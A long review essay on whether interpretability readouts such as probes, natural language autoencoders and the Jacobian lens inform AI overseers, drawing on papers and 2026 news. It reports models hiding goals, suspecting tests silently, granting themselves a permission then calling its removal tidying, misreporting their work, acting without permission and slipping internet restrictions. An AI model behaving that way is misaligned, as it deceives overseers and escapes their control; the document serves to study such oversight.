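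Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish several kinds of explanation. In the weakest kind, X explains Y whenever P(Y | X) differs from P(Y), as hot weather might explain ice cream sales. Scarantino's definition of information has the same condition, so a probe's alarm would count as an explanation of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want causal-mechanistic explanations, which trace every step from cause to effect. They also want explanations to refer to real parts of the network and to be refutable by experiment.

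An explanation can predict every output of a model and still fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test, which requires that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. They call this explanatory faithfulness. For example, someone might say that the small model that learned clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms adds the two numbers and subtracts one full turn if the total runs past the end of the clock. This explanation gives the right output for every input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioral faithfulness, but the model never takes those steps. Anyone who believed it would be wrong about what happens when a researcher changes one of the model's intermediate numbers.

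A concise encoding isn't enough either. Good explanations compress. For example, a pendulum's equation and starting position can replace a long table of its positions. But, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is also shorter than the original, and zipping a document doesn't help anyone understand it. Usable information captures part of the difference, because a person can read only the unzipped file, even though both files have the same mutual information with the document's subject.

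They also hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts the person asking already has and on what she wants to do, since guaranteeing that a model is safe takes more precision than making a crude change to its behavior. Their argument is about what a field of research should aim for, and this dependence makes it harder to turn into a requirement for every overseer. If an alarm raises an auditor's estimate of the probability that a model has a hidden goal from 1% to 15.4%, she has learned something even without an explanation. With an explanation, she would also know what is wrong with the model and might have a reason to expect the probe to work on the next one.

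A supporter of calibration could leave understanding the encoding to specialists. That helps, but an overseer who can't follow a specialist's explanation has to trust it on the specialist's reputation, so she is again relying on a track record. People who insist that the overseer herself must understand the encoding want to avoid this reliance. Their position is most attractive when the specialists have short track records or work for the company being audited.

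### Natural language autoencoders

If the encoding were ordinary English, the overseer would not have to learn a table or a rule. She already knows the words and how they combine, so she can understand a sentence that nobody has written before, including one about a ninth state. Developers of natural language autoencoders try to describe activations this way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the model they want to read, called the target. The first copy, the verbalizer, gets a prompt asking it to describe an activation. They insert the activation h into the prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It receives only z and outputs a list of numbers as its estimate of h.

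The researchers train both models to make the guess close to the original. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the two:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

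Training can't begin from plain copies, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both models on written summaries. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of each text snippet that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to write the summary when given the activation from the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation when given the summary. This typically brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions were leading, because Claude had to imagine what another model was thinking. They expect this to introduce biases, which they did not study carefully.

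The main training uses reinforcement learning and no longer needs summaries. In the version for publicly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each. Descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn a higher reward, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write similar ones. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make more accurate estimates from the verbalizer's descriptions. The finished NLAs explain between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the figure rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors.

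This training doesn't reward the verbalizer for being readable. If it wrote "whvw" for "test" and the reconstructor learned to decode it, the loss would be just as low as with plain English. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. The warm start prevents this at the outset, and so does a penalty on verbalizers whose word choice moves too far from a reference model's. The writing still got steadily worse during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce a private code, though they found little evidence of one in their finished NLAs.

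Variance explained measures usable information, but for the reconstructor rather than the overseer. Xu and colleagues show that for a reader who predicts with linear formulas and a fixed spread, usable information equals the share of variance explained times the total variance. The same algebra applies to the reconstructor. A score of 0.7 therefore measures how much the reconstructor can get from a description. The overseer may get more or less, because she reads "rabbit" in its ordinary sense, while the reconstructor is trained to use the word in whatever way helps rebuild activations. The two meanings agreed at first because of the warm start, but nothing in the loss keeps them the same.

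Some evidence suggests that the main training also helps people who read the descriptions as ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations could be expected to encode, and scores on all five tests improved during this training. On a classification test, however, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers offer several possible reasons for such modest gains, including noise in the test and activations that lacked the relevant information. Still, the reconstructor can evidently improve a lot while the descriptions become only slightly more informative to a reader.

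Even when the English is clear, the overseer understands only what the description says, not how the verbalizer produced it or which part of the activation was responsible. So "understanding the encoding" covers two separate demands, that the overseer know what a readout means and that she know how a state leads to a readout. An NLA does much to meet the first demand, while a simple probe comes closer than an NLA to meeting the second.

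### States without words

An English encoding is also limited if some of a model's states can't be expressed in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools could detect it in the activations. The researchers call this concern speculative and say it hasn't been a barrier in their audits so far.

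Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how much of an activation is in a form that the model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ and token t would affect the final layer at that token and later ones. They averaged this effect over many tokens in a thousand prompts:

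J = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

They multiply any activation h by J and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns numbers into scores for words. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. In one example, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy out a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copying, the list included "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

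This lens makes it easier than an NLA does to understand how a state leads to a readout, because a formula determines each word's place on the list. But the overseer still has to interpret the words. During safety tests, the lens picked up "fake" and "fictional" in some models' activations. Those words could mean that a model thinks its whole situation is invented, or only that it doubts an email it has just read.

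Only a small part of an activation was in this ready-to-say form. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation with a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25, and this part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. They also obtained patterns for individual concepts by asking the model to talk about each one and subtracting the average for a hundred other concepts. Typically 6% to 7% of a concept's pattern was in the ready-to-say part.

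The small, ready-to-say part has most of the influence over what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the pattern representing its choice, say soccer, with the pattern representing another item, say rugby. Swapping only the ready-to-say part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainder, at the same strength, did so in 5%. Even that effect disappeared when they stopped the remainder from changing the ready-to-say part in later layers.

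The lens can miss properties that people have words for, so 93% of a concept isn't necessarily beyond human language. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model chose "unacceptable", so it must have used the grammar of the sentence, but "adjective" didn't appear near the top of the lens's list. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. In the first case, the model had used a property without having its name ready. The lens also covers only single-token words, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to name.

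NLAs' descriptions allow the reconstructor to recover 60% to 80% of the variance, compared with the lens's 10%, though the figures come from different models and aren't directly comparable. The NLA figures may also overstate how much of the activation the descriptions put into words, because the reconstructor is made from the target's own early layers. When it reads a description of a rhyming couplet, it may recreate some of the processing that the couplet caused in the target. It could then rebuild parts of the activation that the description never mentions, and the overseer wouldn't read about them.

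Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate concepts that people merely lack from alien concepts, which people could never understand. The Fourier method for clock arithmetic was of the first kind, since researchers worked it out even though it was unfamiliar as an account of how the model added. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that there are few or no alien concepts that matter. In the strong version of their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", people can understand everything important to how a suitable class of intelligent systems behaves, and in the weak version they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either version and leave that to future work.

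If the conjecture is false, strictly requiring an overseer to understand the encoding has the odd consequence that the overseer could learn nothing about an alien state. Yet the sleeper-agent score would have sorted inputs just as well if no human could ever say what its direction represented. An overseer who saw a high score could reasonably conclude that the model was in the state it enters when triggered, and stop the model.

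## The view that a readout informs only if it improves the overseer's judgment

The overseer who stops a triggered model has made the right decision, and some researchers think that is what counts. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation of a model as valuable insofar as it improves the decisions of whoever receives it. Applied to readouts, this means that a readout informs an overseer only if it improves her judgment of the model. Being causally connected to the model's internal state may help, and so may being written in clear English, but neither is enough.

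*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how a description can be faithful or clear and still not help people predict what a model will do. A model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, determine how it responds to every input, so no description could be more faithful. But people can predict almost nothing from a printout of them. For a clear but unhelpful explanation, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who relied on this explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

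### Uplift

Uplift is the difference between two measurements of an overseer's performance:

uplift = performance with the readout − performance without it

Performance could be the share of models the overseer classifies correctly. Everything else she has must be the same with and without the readout. If she classifies 80% of models correctly in both cases, the readout has contributed nothing.

The condition without the readout is called the baseline, and its most important part is the transcript. If the baseline left out the transcript, an activation oracle that only reconstructs the transcript would get credit for things the overseer could have read herself. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared an AI investigator that had activation readouts with one that had only the transcript, and found no uplift from any of the three kinds of readout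 tested.

The baseline should also include whatever the overseer already knows, which is difficult to list. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) suggests treating the decisions she makes without the readout as a summary of her knowledge. It then measures how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with both those decisions and the readout than with the decisions alone.

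Researchers can compare overseers' judgments with and without a readout in different ways. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same predictor answers first without an explanation and then with one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses two phases, with both people and language models as predictors. Testing the same predictors in both phases avoids comparing a talented group with a weaker one, but a person might do better the second time just because she has had longer to think. Randomly giving the readout to half of the overseers avoids that problem, although it takes more people to detect a small effect.

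### Predicting what the model would do

To measure performance, researchers need questions with known answers, which they can get by changing a model's input and observing its output. Chen and colleagues' test, counterfactual simulatability, is whether an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers to changed inputs. For example, if a model's explanation for answering that eagles can fly is that all birds can fly, the observer should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation passes the test, even though penguins can't fly.

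Chen and colleagues had language models write several changed questions for each explanation. An observer then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers discarded the questions for which it implied none, put the rest to the model, and calculated

precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[ h(x′) = M(x′) ]

where C is the set of remaining questions, h(x′) is the observer's prediction for question x′ and M(x′) is the model's answer. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so precision is the share of correct predictions. They also measured an explanation's generality, which is higher when the questions in C are more varied. "Humans do not consume meat" has implications for more kinds of question than "Muslims do not consume pork."

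On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found an explanation, although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a convincing explanation will help her predict the model.

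These figures don't measure uplift, because Chen and colleagues tested observers only with the explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline, in which the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. They also adjusted for how much room the baseline leaves for improvement:

normalized gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

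where A is the predictor's accuracy. An increase from 70% to 80% is a gain of 10 percentage points and a normalized gain of one third, since it removes a third of the errors. An increase from 90% to 100% is also 10 points, but it removes all of them. If explanations make the predictor worse, the result is negative.

Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 models' explanations of their own answers, with five language models as predictors. In one task, the model judged whether a patient had heart disease, and the predictors had to predict its conclusion about a patient who differed in one or two respects. Across the 18 models, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, so the benefit didn't come only from reading a sensible argument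 for that answer.

Even so, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, explaining that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An overseer who knows only the average uplift could easily trust an explanation like this.

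The same test works for readouts, because a probe score, a list of features or an NLA's description can replace the written explanation. Researchers can therefore compare tools with very different outputs. But the result depends on which changes to the input they choose. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer also has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. A wrong prediction would then be weak evidence against the explanation, which is one reason Mayne and colleagues kept their changes small.

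### What a readout is worth to a decision

Decision theory offers another way to measure performance, by the losses that follow from the overseer's decisions. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal S as

v(S) = L₀ − L_S

where L₀ is the lowest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve without the signal and L_S is the lowest she can achieve with it. Like usable information, this value is never negative.

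In the earlier example, each of the company's models has a 1% chance of having a hidden goal, and the probe catches 90% of those that do. Suppose that holding back a release means a loss of 1 unit, and releasing a model with a hidden goal means a loss of 20. Without the probe, releasing a model has an expected loss of 0.01 × 20 = 0.20, which is less than 1, so the auditor releases it. The two expected losses are equal when the chance of a hidden goal is 5%, so she should hold back a release only if the chance is higher than that.

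If the probe has a 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm raises the chance that the model has a hidden goal to 15.4%, and she should hold the release. Alarms occur for 5.85% of models, so holding adds 0.0585 to her expected loss per model. The probe misses a tenth of the models with hidden goals, which adds 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. Her total expected loss is about 0.08, so the probe lowers it by about 0.12 units per model.

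With a 20% false-alarm rate, an alarm raises the chance of a hidden goal to only 4.3%. That is more than four times her earlier estimate, but she should still release the model, so the probe is worth nothing to her.

| What the auditor has | What she does after an alarm | Expected loss | Gain from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | 0.20 | – |
| A probe with 5% false alarms | Holds the release | 0.08 | 0.12 |
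| A probe with 20% false alarms | Releases the model | 0.20 | 0 |
| A probe with 20% false alarms that she thinks has 5% | Holds the release | 0.23 | −0.03 |

In the last row, the probe does harm because the auditor trusts the old error rate and holds back about a fifth of all models, nearly all of them harmless. Amin and colleagues express the benefit people get from a signal as its value under the best possible use minus a penalty for how they actually use it. Here the value is 0 and the penalty is about 0.03.

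The probe with 20% false alarms still seems to inform the auditor, even though its alarm doesn't change her decision. If the loss from releasing a model with a hidden goal were 30 instead of 20, she should hold a release whenever the chance of a hidden goal is above 3.3%. The same alarm would then change her decision, and the probe would be worth about 0.06, although the probe and her beliefs after an alarm would be the same as before.

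A supporter of this view can avoid the problem by counting the auditor's beliefs as part of her judgment. Suppose she reports a probability and researchers score it by log loss, the measure used for the coded readouts. Amin and colleagues note that a signal's value then equals its mutual information with the state. By that measure, the probe with 20% false alarms provides 0.016 bits per model, about half the 0.033 bits provided by the probe with 5%, even though it has no value for the release decision.

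### Readouts combined with other evidence

A readout's value also depends on what the auditor knows from elsewhere. Amin and colleagues call the extra value its marginal value, which for a readout and a transcript is

v(readout | transcript) = v(readout, transcript) − v(transcript)

Suppose an odd sentence appears in the transcripts of 40% of models with a hidden goal and 10% of the others. Seeing it raises the chance of a hidden goal from 1% to 3.9%, so the auditor should still release the model. An alarm from the probe with 20% false alarms isn't enough on its own to justify holding the release either. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent for each kind of model, together they raise the chance to 15.4%, and she should hold the release. Using both lowers her expected loss from 0.20 to about 0.15. The probe therefore helps the auditor only if she has also read the transcript.

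A readout that overlaps with the transcript can make the overseer's judgment worse. Suppose a verbalizer's description only repeats the odd sentence from the transcript. The auditor's estimate should stay at 3.9%, but if she treats the description as separate evidence, she will count the sentence twice and raise her estimate to 13.9%. She then holds back a model that she should have released. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, people who make this mistake can decide worse after receiving an informative signal. When the overlap is high enough, the best arrangement is for either the person or the AI to decide alone.

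### When uplift is misleading

A readout may fail to improve an overseer's judgment because the overseer can't interpret it, just as an X-ray can show a broken bone that an untrained viewer misses. Guo and colleagues tried to distinguish this from a lack of useful information in the readout by calculating how much an ideal reader could have gained. They trained two small models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without, and asked a language model to judge which kind it was shown. Its evidence included the most important features from a sparse autoencoder. They estimated that an ideal reader could get about 96% of the available benefit from the top three features. The language model's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five. In this case, training the reader would probably help more than improving the readout.

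Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from a model's input and output can't help an ideal reader who already has both, so it can help real readers only if they miss things. Activations also depend on the model's weights, which an auditor can't work out from one transcript. An activation readout could therefore inform even an ideal reader of the transcript, though it isn't guaranteed to.

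Someone who judges readouts by uplift can accept all this. A true readout that the overseer ignored didn't inform her, even if it would have informed somebody else. But a researcher who finds zero uplift should try other readers before concluding that the tool is useless.

Conversely, a readout can raise scores without containing any information. Suppose 30 of 100 test models have hidden goals, and an auditor working alone classifies 60 correctly. If she is then given a readout that always reads "no hidden goal" and believes it every time, she will classify 70 correctly, an uplift of 10 points, but miss every hidden goal. Testing more models in the same proportions wouldn't expose the problem, because the readout would still be right about 70% of them. Guo and colleagues see a sign of bad task design when people start out scoring lower than they would by always giving the best single answer.

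Researchers can check for this by including a meaningless readout. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people looked for fake hotel reviews. Highlighting random words had raised accuracy by 7 points, while highlights from a real explanation method had raised it by 10. Most of the apparent benefit of the real highlights may therefore have had nothing to do with which words they marked. Reporting missed hidden goals and false alarms separately also helps, since the auditor in the example above would have looked much worse on missed goals.

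### Tests with known answers

A more basic difficulty is that researchers can measure uplift only when they have another way to find the right answer, and overseers least need a readout in those cases. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the investigator predicts whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior, which anyone with access to the model could check by making the edit. But no such experiment can directly show whether Claude silently recognized the blackmail scenario as a test.

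Karvonen and colleagues concede that doing well on their test isn't useful in itself, but argue that every test of behavioral explanations has much the same problem. Interpretability tools matter most where nothing else can check them, so nobody knows how far to trust them there. They argue that the best available substitute is a proxy task, which has known answers but involves the same kind of question as the real cases. In theirs, as in a real audit, a model has done something unexpected and the investigator has to work out why. Good results give people some reason to trust a tool where they can't check it, while poor results suggest that it will also struggle with harder cases.

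Their main caveat is that a proxy is useful only to the extent that it overlaps with the real cases. A test based on editing prompts covers causes that appear in the prompt, whereas an auditor may be looking for a motive that appears nowhere in it. Karvonen and colleagues reply that many of their cases still depend on how the model internally represents the prompt, such as how it interprets an ambiguous sentence. This is a reasonable defense, but failure on the test is still harder to generalize from than success, because a transcript that contains the cause gives the investigator a strong baseline and leaves less for a readout to add. The same readout might add more if the transcript contained no clue.

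Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have tried measuring progress without such tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how they spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged largely by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few active features. They found it unclear what an improvement in that measure meant. They learned more by testing predictions about tasks. For example, they predicted that probes built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this turned out to be mostly false.

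The researchers suggest choosing a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the real goal. The answer can change once people start optimizing for the task. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the approach, identifies this as the approach's main risk. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now." It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that lies strategically. The researchers' remedy is to keep looking for ways a tool could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, including by testing tools on different kinds of data, and to replace the task when they find one.

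## The view that internal evidence must be backed by behavior people can check

The auditor who uses a readout often doesn't decide what happens to the model. She may have to persuade a company's board to give up a profitable release, and the board will ask why it should believe her. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), an essay from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, argues that readouts alone are unlikely to persuade people like the board members that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't want. Evidence of misalignment is legible if the people who must act on it can follow it and find it convincing.

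### A warning nobody can check

The essay's main example is a reporter, a component that researchers add to a model and train to answer questions honestly about what the model knows or to predict the consequences of its actions. Suppose a model proposes a small change to the software that runs a power grid. The reporter predicts that the consequences will be terrible and are unlikely to be accidental. Engineers study the change and find nothing wrong with it. Even after asking for an explanation, they can't see how the change would cause harm.

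Redwood Research doubts that the company would then do anything drastic, such as withdrawing the model, even if theory and experiments supported the reporter extremely well. It thinks such strong support is unlikely. It also expects little response if a deception probe's scores rise suspiciously when researchers give the model a fake opportunity to escape.

The reporter in this example may well be right, but its track record is the only reason to believe it, and most board members can't judge that record. If the model had instead emailed the grid's passwords to a stranger, the board members could read the email. However, Redwood Research doesn't claim that solid behavioral evidence would always be enough.

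Some harmful actions may be too subtle for people to recognize unaided. One proposed remedy is debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge about whether an action is harmful. Redwood Research thinks debate could help people understand more, but that a system with superhuman knowledge might still act in ways no debate could explain to them. It could then do harm without leaving evidence that would convince people.

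### Who has to be informed

Whether a warning like the reporter's informs overseers depends on which overseers one has in mind. A specialist who trusts the error rates of the earlier probe, the one with 5% false alarms, raises her estimate of a hidden goal from 1% to 15.4% after an alarm. Now suppose a board member thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the rates are right. Otherwise, he thinks, the probe is useless and alarms on about 6% of models whether they have a hidden goal or not. After an alarm, his estimate is

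0.2 × 15.4% + 0.8 × 1% = 3.9%

The threshold for holding back a release in the earlier example was 5%, so the specialist would hold the model back and the board member would release it. The board member isn't unreasonable, since he can't check the probe himself.

If the model does have a hidden goal, the alarm has informed both of them, because it has brought their beliefs closer to the truth. Redwood Research's argument is mainly about the next step, from belief to decision, and it concerns only decisions that require large sacrifices. One reader replied that internal evidence can help people who want accurate beliefs even if it never convinces the public, which the essay also allows.

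A regulator or a member of the public is even less familiar with the method and may have to rely on specialists whom the company pays. Another reader pointed out that someone who would rather not find a problem can dismiss an internal signal more easily than behavior that everyone understands.

Redwood Research limits its claim to human decision-makers. It suggests that internal evidence might be enough to convince AI systems if they eventually make the important decisions. For routine decisions, an automated filter can already act on a readout without convincing anyone.

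### What internal evidence can still do

A readout can lead an auditor to behavior that she can show to others. If it suggests that a model acts differently when it handles passwords, she can try prompts about passwords until the model does something plainly wrong. An essay from Redwood Research warns that a sufficiently intense search might make any model look misaligned, so she would also have to show that her search wasn't that intense. One reply to the essay compared using a readout this way to a discovery about an image classifier. By studying the classifier's internals, researchers found that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make it label the picture a shark. Anyone could then see the mistake without knowing how the researchers found it.

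Readouts can also help people interpret behavior they have already seen, for example by suggesting whether a model that ruined a safety experiment was careless or did it deliberately. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) describes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that added code to a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had. It then removed the code and described this as innocent tidying, while an activation verbalizer's description was "cleanup to avoid detection." Redwood Research would count a readout like this as some evidence for one interpretation, but doesn't expect it to be most of the evidence in a public case. The case would be stronger if a model's internal reasoning looked malicious and also predicted its later behavior, because people could check the predictions.

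The few people who trust a method can act on its results themselves. A company's engineers might restrict what a suspect model can do, if doing so wouldn't make it much less useful. Researchers could use a detector to compare ways of removing misalignment. A reader objected that optimizing a model against a detector may only teach it to hide its misalignment from that detector. Redwood Research wants detectors used for this purpose to be robust, but it may be difficult to build one that stays accurate when models are optimized against it.

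The last use is to trigger commitments made in advance. Redwood Research imagines a legally binding contract that takes effect when a detector gives a certain result, which would amount to a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. If the board in the example had agreed to delay any model that set off the probe, the company would have to delay this one, even though the skeptical member puts the chance of a hidden goal at only 3.9%. Someone would still have had to persuade him to sign, but that may be easier before a particular release is at stake, and he might sign because he doesn't expect the probe to go off.

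### The hope for a brain scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts much more hope in internal evidence. He compares looking for deception by interacting with a model to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him, which he says may be worth something but is obviously unreliable.

In later tests by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, neither Mythos Preview nor another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But all the models tested could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when prompted, and the institute couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognized a test.

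Amodei wants a checkup for models, similar to a brain scan, that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly that even very advanced AI could be diagnosed reliably within five to ten years, but he worried that this might be too late.

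Amodei also thinks it is hard to rally support for dealing with the risks when people can't see inside models, because nobody can catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. People are left to argue over theories that some find compelling and others find laughable. Redwood Research's essay came out first, and its author later took Amodei to be implying that internal evidence could win support without behavior to back it up. Another reader thought it more natural to use a scan to understand a model, then use that understanding to produce behavior people can check.

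Another reply to the essay explained how a scan might become convincing by itself. Doctors sometimes treat patients who have no outward symptoms for abnormal electrical activity in the brain, because they know it is an early sign of illness. Researchers could likewise show that a probe's score correlates with deception that people can recognize, and then rely on the probe for models whose actions people can no longer follow.

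This is the calibration view applied to persuasion. It has the same weakness, because unfamiliar models may differ from the tested ones far more than one patient's brain differs from another's. The essay's author accepted that successes of this kind would make internal evidence more convincing, but doubted that the effect would be large unless there were many such successes, involving misalignment in models that companies actually use.

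One critic thought the essay's worry didn't apply to a good probe, because investigators would follow up on an alarm and either find convincing evidence of misalignment or discover that the alarm was false. That is plausible for a hidden goal that some prompt can bring out. Following up helps less in the power grid case, where the engineers already have the suspicious action in front of them and can't see what is wrong with it.

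Another critic complained that the essay offers little argument for its prediction about people, and suggested looking at how governments came to act on tobacco and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The author conceded that the essay should have explained its reasoning more fully. The ozone case gives some support to Amodei's side, since governments acted on scientists' measurements even though hardly anyone can examine the ozone layer personally. But those measurements came from many independent groups, whereas a single company may control both a model's activations and the tools for reading them.

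### Readouts and release decisions in 2026

In its published goals for 2026, Anthropic committed to including interpretability findings in its alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave and whether that fits the company's intentions. In October, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of these assessments. All its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about its models' abilities and risks, included interpretability evidence, but that doesn't establish how much the evidence affected any decision.

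Transformer reports that in about 29% of behavioral test transcripts, interpretability tools showed Mythos Preview suspecting a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) indicates that the company dealt with this mainly by monitoring the model's behavior in real internal work, where there was no test to recognize.

Its second check used steering to suppress the model's internal patterns related to being tested. The model became somewhat more likely to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic treats this as "some evidence" that the model wasn't saving bad behavior for realistic situations, but acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal such behavior.

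Anthropic also tested its auditing methods on a model it had trained to insert bugs into code only after several sessions that shared a memory file. The audit missed the problem. Automated monitoring did detect the harmful behavior, but it can do so only after a model has begun to misbehave.

Transformer explains that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at cyberattacks, not because of concern about its alignment. The readouts that indicated concealment came from earlier versions, and the final version seemed to behave better, so Anthropic didn't have to decide whether those readouts alone justified withholding the finished model.

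Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later in April 2026, raised that question more directly. According to the website All Things How, suppressing the model's internal patterns related to being tested increased its deceptive behavior more than the same step had in earlier models. Anthropic noted that the finding needed further work and released the model before fully resolving it. The evidence was partly behavioral, since people could read the deceptive replies. But the replies came from a model whose activations researchers had altered, so a skeptic could attribute the deception to that change. Anthropic may also have thought the effect too small to justify a delay.

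In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, readouts again helped to explain behavior that was already visible. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that it was breaking the rules.

OpenAI made a different decision in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributes the decision to two areas where the model did worse than its predecessor. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety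 concerns* (2026), Jain says that OpenAI sets an extremely high bar for models it releases to users.

News reports call these tests internal because OpenAI ran them itself, not because it examined the model's activations. Both of Jain's reasons concern behavior, which an engineer could check by comparing the model's account of its work with a record of its actions and permissions. Her statements do not establish whether readouts also played a part.

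Mint reports that OpenAI had also responded to behavior a week earlier, when it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Both decisions fit Redwood Research's view that behavior can move a company to take costly action. They are weaker support for its claim that internal evidence alone would not. A better test would be whether a company released a model that behaved well everywhere but had alarming readouts.

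## How a readout is checked when the internal state cannot be seen

If a well-behaved model has alarming readouts, somebody has to find out whether the readouts are right without any bad behavior to go by. Physicists once had a similar difficulty with temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang analyzes it in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, lays out the problem in four steps:

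1. People want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. They can't observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. To do this they need a law that gives X for each value of Y, written X = f(Y).
4. They can't discover or test that law by experiment, because they would have to know both X and Y already.

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). It mattered in practice because thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26.

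In 1772, De Luc tried to find out which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water and calculating how warm each mixture should be. Mercury came closest to his calculations. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought, and Haüy's implied that they were colder. Measuring how much heat each degree takes would have required a thermometer that everyone already trusted.

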